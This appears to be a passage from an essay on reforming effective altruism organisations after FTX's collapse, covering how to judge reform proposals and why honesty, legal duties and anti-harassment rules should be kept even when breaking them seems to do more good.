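After FTX collapsed, people on the Forum argued about the romantic relationship between Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda. One thought that people who knew about the relationship should have seen it as a warning sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, replied that two firms with so much to gain from colluding needed strict checks whether or not their chief executives were dating. Someone who worked in financial risk management answered that paying special attention to such relationships is fundamental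 to the job. These views are compatible, but the relationship got more attention than it deserved. Disclosing it would not have stopped Alameda from taking customers' money, but strictly separating the two firms' bank accounts would have made that much harder.

Another commenter on Bensinger's post compared the aftermath of FTX to that of a school shooting. People may reasonably discuss measures that would not have prevented that shooting, as long as they don't claim otherwise. A reformer can check her estimate of a reform's benefit by listing the last five things that went wrong at an organisation and marking those the reform would have prevented. If she marks only the one she is angry about, her estimate is probably too high. Her anger may still be justified, and people who were never affected by a problem can underrate it just as badly.

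Some projects have names that imply more than they can deliver. The 2023 "task force" on reform was mostly Wise's work, and according to a comment on *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* (2023), other senior people in the movement had not really commissioned or overseen it. The name was misleading partly because many members already believed that somebody was in charge. MacAskill's *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* (2023) warns that people who see a gap may assume the central organisations will deal with it, and do nothing themselves. One way to spot the problem is to compare a project's name with its staffing. If a "commission on governance" consists of two people working one day a week, others should probably carry on with their own plans.

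MacAskill also says that many proposals go nowhere because no person or organisation is responsible for effective altruism as a whole. A call for the movement to do something rarely has any effect unless it is aimed at a particular person or project. He says that when something hasn't happened, it is usually because nobody tried, and he cautions against assuming that better-informed people considered the idea and rejected it. In November 2023, Wise and Gooen described most of the projects on their list as "still available if someone wants to make them happen".

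Lizka Vaintrob (2022), in *EA should taboo “EA should”*, recommends rewriting any sentence that begins with "EA should". "EA should fund" a certain project might become "the Long-Term Future Fund should fund" it, so the people who run that fund know the message is for them. The writer may also discover that they already fund it. A commenter added that such sentences leave out trade-offs, and suggested stating what would be worth giving up. A proposal for reform might then read, "The trustees of this charity should appoint someone outside it to hear complaints by June, even if this delays the new website."

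Rewriting an "EA should" sentence does not give its writer any power. One commenter thought that people write "EA should" because they feel powerless and doubt that a large organisation would take their proposal seriously. MacAskill describes the movement as a "do-ocracy", in which anyone who wants something done should do it. That works for a reading list or a new student group, but no volunteer can make a charity open its records or replace its trustees. MacAskill worried that readers would think he was denying leaders' responsibility. He lists 17 senior figures, including himself, and estimates that Open Philanthropy provided around 70 per cent of the money for building the movement, so reformers do have specific people to address. A reformer whose plan needs one of them to agree should ask that person before spending two months on it.

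### Obligations outside the calculation

All of these are errors in estimating or comparing, but some obligations should not be part of the comparison at all. Philosophers call them side constraints, which are limits on what someone may do to reach a goal. A driver late for a wedding may take the fastest road, but she doesn't consider how many minutes she would save by driving across a playground full of children.

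Legal duties are the simplest case. A charity has to keep proper accounts and spend restricted donations on the purpose they were given for, even if its staff could achieve more with the time or money elsewhere. It can still look for the way to comply that takes the least time and money. It should also distinguish a legal duty from legal advice. MacAskill drafted a blog post soon after FTX collapsed, but his lawyers strongly opposed speaking publicly, for reasons he did not fully understand. Such advice is an estimate of risk, and a client may weigh it against other people's need for an explanation. MacAskill wrote in 2024 that he still felt "pretty clueless" about what the right decisions would have been.

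An employer also has to protect staff from harassment. An employee did not agree to put up with it so that her colleagues could finish a paper, and the employer would need her agreement however important the paper was. The employer may still consider time when choosing how to protect her. For example, if moving the harasser to another team or bringing in an outside investigator would each keep her safe, it may choose the faster option.

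The same applies to honesty with donors. Suppose a donor asks whether a charity enforces its conflict-of-interest policy, and the director knows that nobody has looked at it for two years. A truthful answer might lose the charity a grant for useful safety research. But the donor is asking so she can decide for herself whether to trust the charity, and a false answer would take that decision away from her. The director has to tell her the truth but doesn't have to fix the problem immediately.

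Reformers may be tempted to call their proposals obligations so that nobody can ask how much time they would take. One test is who could rightly complain if the reform did not happen, and about what. An employee could rightly complain that nobody read her report of harassment. A Forum user who dislikes how the site weights votes may have a good idea for improving it, but the site's owners haven't wronged him by spending their time on something else. It also matters who has the obligation. The employer has a duty to protect the employee. A researcher at another organisation who hears about the case should not help to hide it, but she does not have to give up two months of work over it.

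### Why keep a rule when breaking it seems to do more good

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, will object that these obligations need the same justification as everything else. If protecting an employee or telling a donor the truth made extinction more likely, it would be strange to insist on it. A comment on *Astronomical Cake* makes a strong version of this argument. Almost nobody, it points out, thinks integrity so valuable in itself that you should never lie even if humanity's entire future depended on it. The commenter concludes that the intrinsic value of integrity makes no practical difference to what a longtermist should do, because every reasonable view agrees with utilitarianism when the stakes are high enough. (Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.)

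The argument is persuasive about the case it describes, but much less so about a director who wants to save 20 hours by ignoring a complaint, because she can't know whether humanity's future depends on those hours. She might answer that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction outweighs one employee's distress, but a scandal could also slightly raise the chance of extinction, for instance by driving away researchers or making officials distrust the people who warn them about AI. If she counts tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, she also has to count tiny probabilities of enormous harms, and she has no reliable way to compare them.

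A director is also a poor judge of whether her own case is an exception to a rule. Suppose that breaking the rule would do more good than harm in 10 of 1,000 tempting cases, and that she judges 90 per cent of cases correctly. She will break the rule in 9 of the 10 cases where she should, and in 99 of the 990 where she should not. When she breaks it, she will be wrong 11 times for every time she is right, so she would do better never to break it unless a justified exception does at least 11 times as much good as an unjustified one does harm. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever real exceptions are rare and the person judging is imperfect. Under pressure she may judge far fewer than 90 per cent of cases correctly, especially if keeping the rule would embarrass her.

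If astronomical stakes were enough to justify breaking a rule, people who work on existential risk would find exceptions everywhere. Their belief in the mission's importance would let them argue that almost any exception might do a million times as much good.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave another reason for fixed rules in *We must be very clear* (2022), which he posted as FTX was collapsing. He argued that committing credibly and in advance to principles such as never engaging in fraud is extremely advantageous, because others then know they can rely on you. A charity gets this benefit only if people believe it will keep the rule even when breaking it looks beneficial. A donor who knows that the director will lie whenever she estimates that lying would do more good has reason to doubt everything she says. Hubinger also thought that the damage FTX had caused would probably outweigh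 the good its donations had done.

His argument is about results, so a consequentialist can accept it. A commenter replied by quoting a Centre for Effective Altruism principle that is also about results, since it bases integrity on the view that trust, cooperation and accurate information are "essential to doing good". Someone who thinks harassment wrongs the person harassed, whatever its consequences, will find this an odd way to explain why an employer should stop it, but can still agree with the consequentialist about what the employer should do.

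MacAskill made a similar argument in the week FTX collapsed, when he condemned what the company appeared to have done. In posts quoted in the Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means*, he said the movement had emphasised honesty and common-sense moral constraints for years. He wrote that a "clear-thinking EA should strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning", and that anyone who thought they were an exception was fooling themselves. He pointed to earlier warnings in his own book and in writing by Toby Ord and Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky.

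The record before FTX was a little less clear. In a 2017 article on harmful careers, MacAskill and Benjamin Todd mostly advised against causing harm for the sake of a greater good, but allowed that there might be extraordinary exceptions. Bankman-Fried went further, writing years before FTX failed that people should ultimately judge each act by its results, even if they often think in terms of rules. On that view, a rule is a convenient approximation that people should drop when the calculation seems clear enough. This belief is dangerous in someone who controls other people's money, because he does the calculation himself.

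MacAskill later put more weight on a different explanation, that most fraudsters do not weigh the benefits of fraud against the risk of punishment and instead fail to "conceptualise what they're doing as fraud". David Althaus discusses this view in *What should the EA community learn from the FTX / SBF disaster?* and objects that failing to notice is itself a sign of bad character, because scrupulous people constantly wonder whether they are doing wrong. There is also some evidence against applying MacAskill's explanation to FTX. Axios' *William MacAskill has re-entered the chat* (2024) notes Ellison's testimony that Bankman-Fried told Alameda to start taking customers' funds well before the cryptocurrency markets came under strain, which does not sound like someone failing to think in a crisis.

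Whichever of them is right about fraudsters, a charity can't leave its safeguards to the judgement of the person they are meant to restrain. That person may not recognise the fraud, and so never weigh it up, or may recognise it and go ahead anyway. According to Axios, MacAskill resolved after the crisis to encourage ordinary corporate governance wherever he is involved, and to stop thinking of other effective altruists as morally exceptional.

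This means writing the rules on harassment and honesty before anyone needs them, and plainly enough that a tired director will notice when she is about to break one. "Act on a harassment complaint within two working days" is better than "take complaints seriously", because a director who has done nothing by the third day can't persuade herself that she has complied. The list should be short, since people who have to follow fifty absolute rules will soon start making exceptions. If the director still believes she has found a real exception, she should put it to a trustee who has nothing to gain from it, and be willing to explain it afterwards to the donor or employee concerned.
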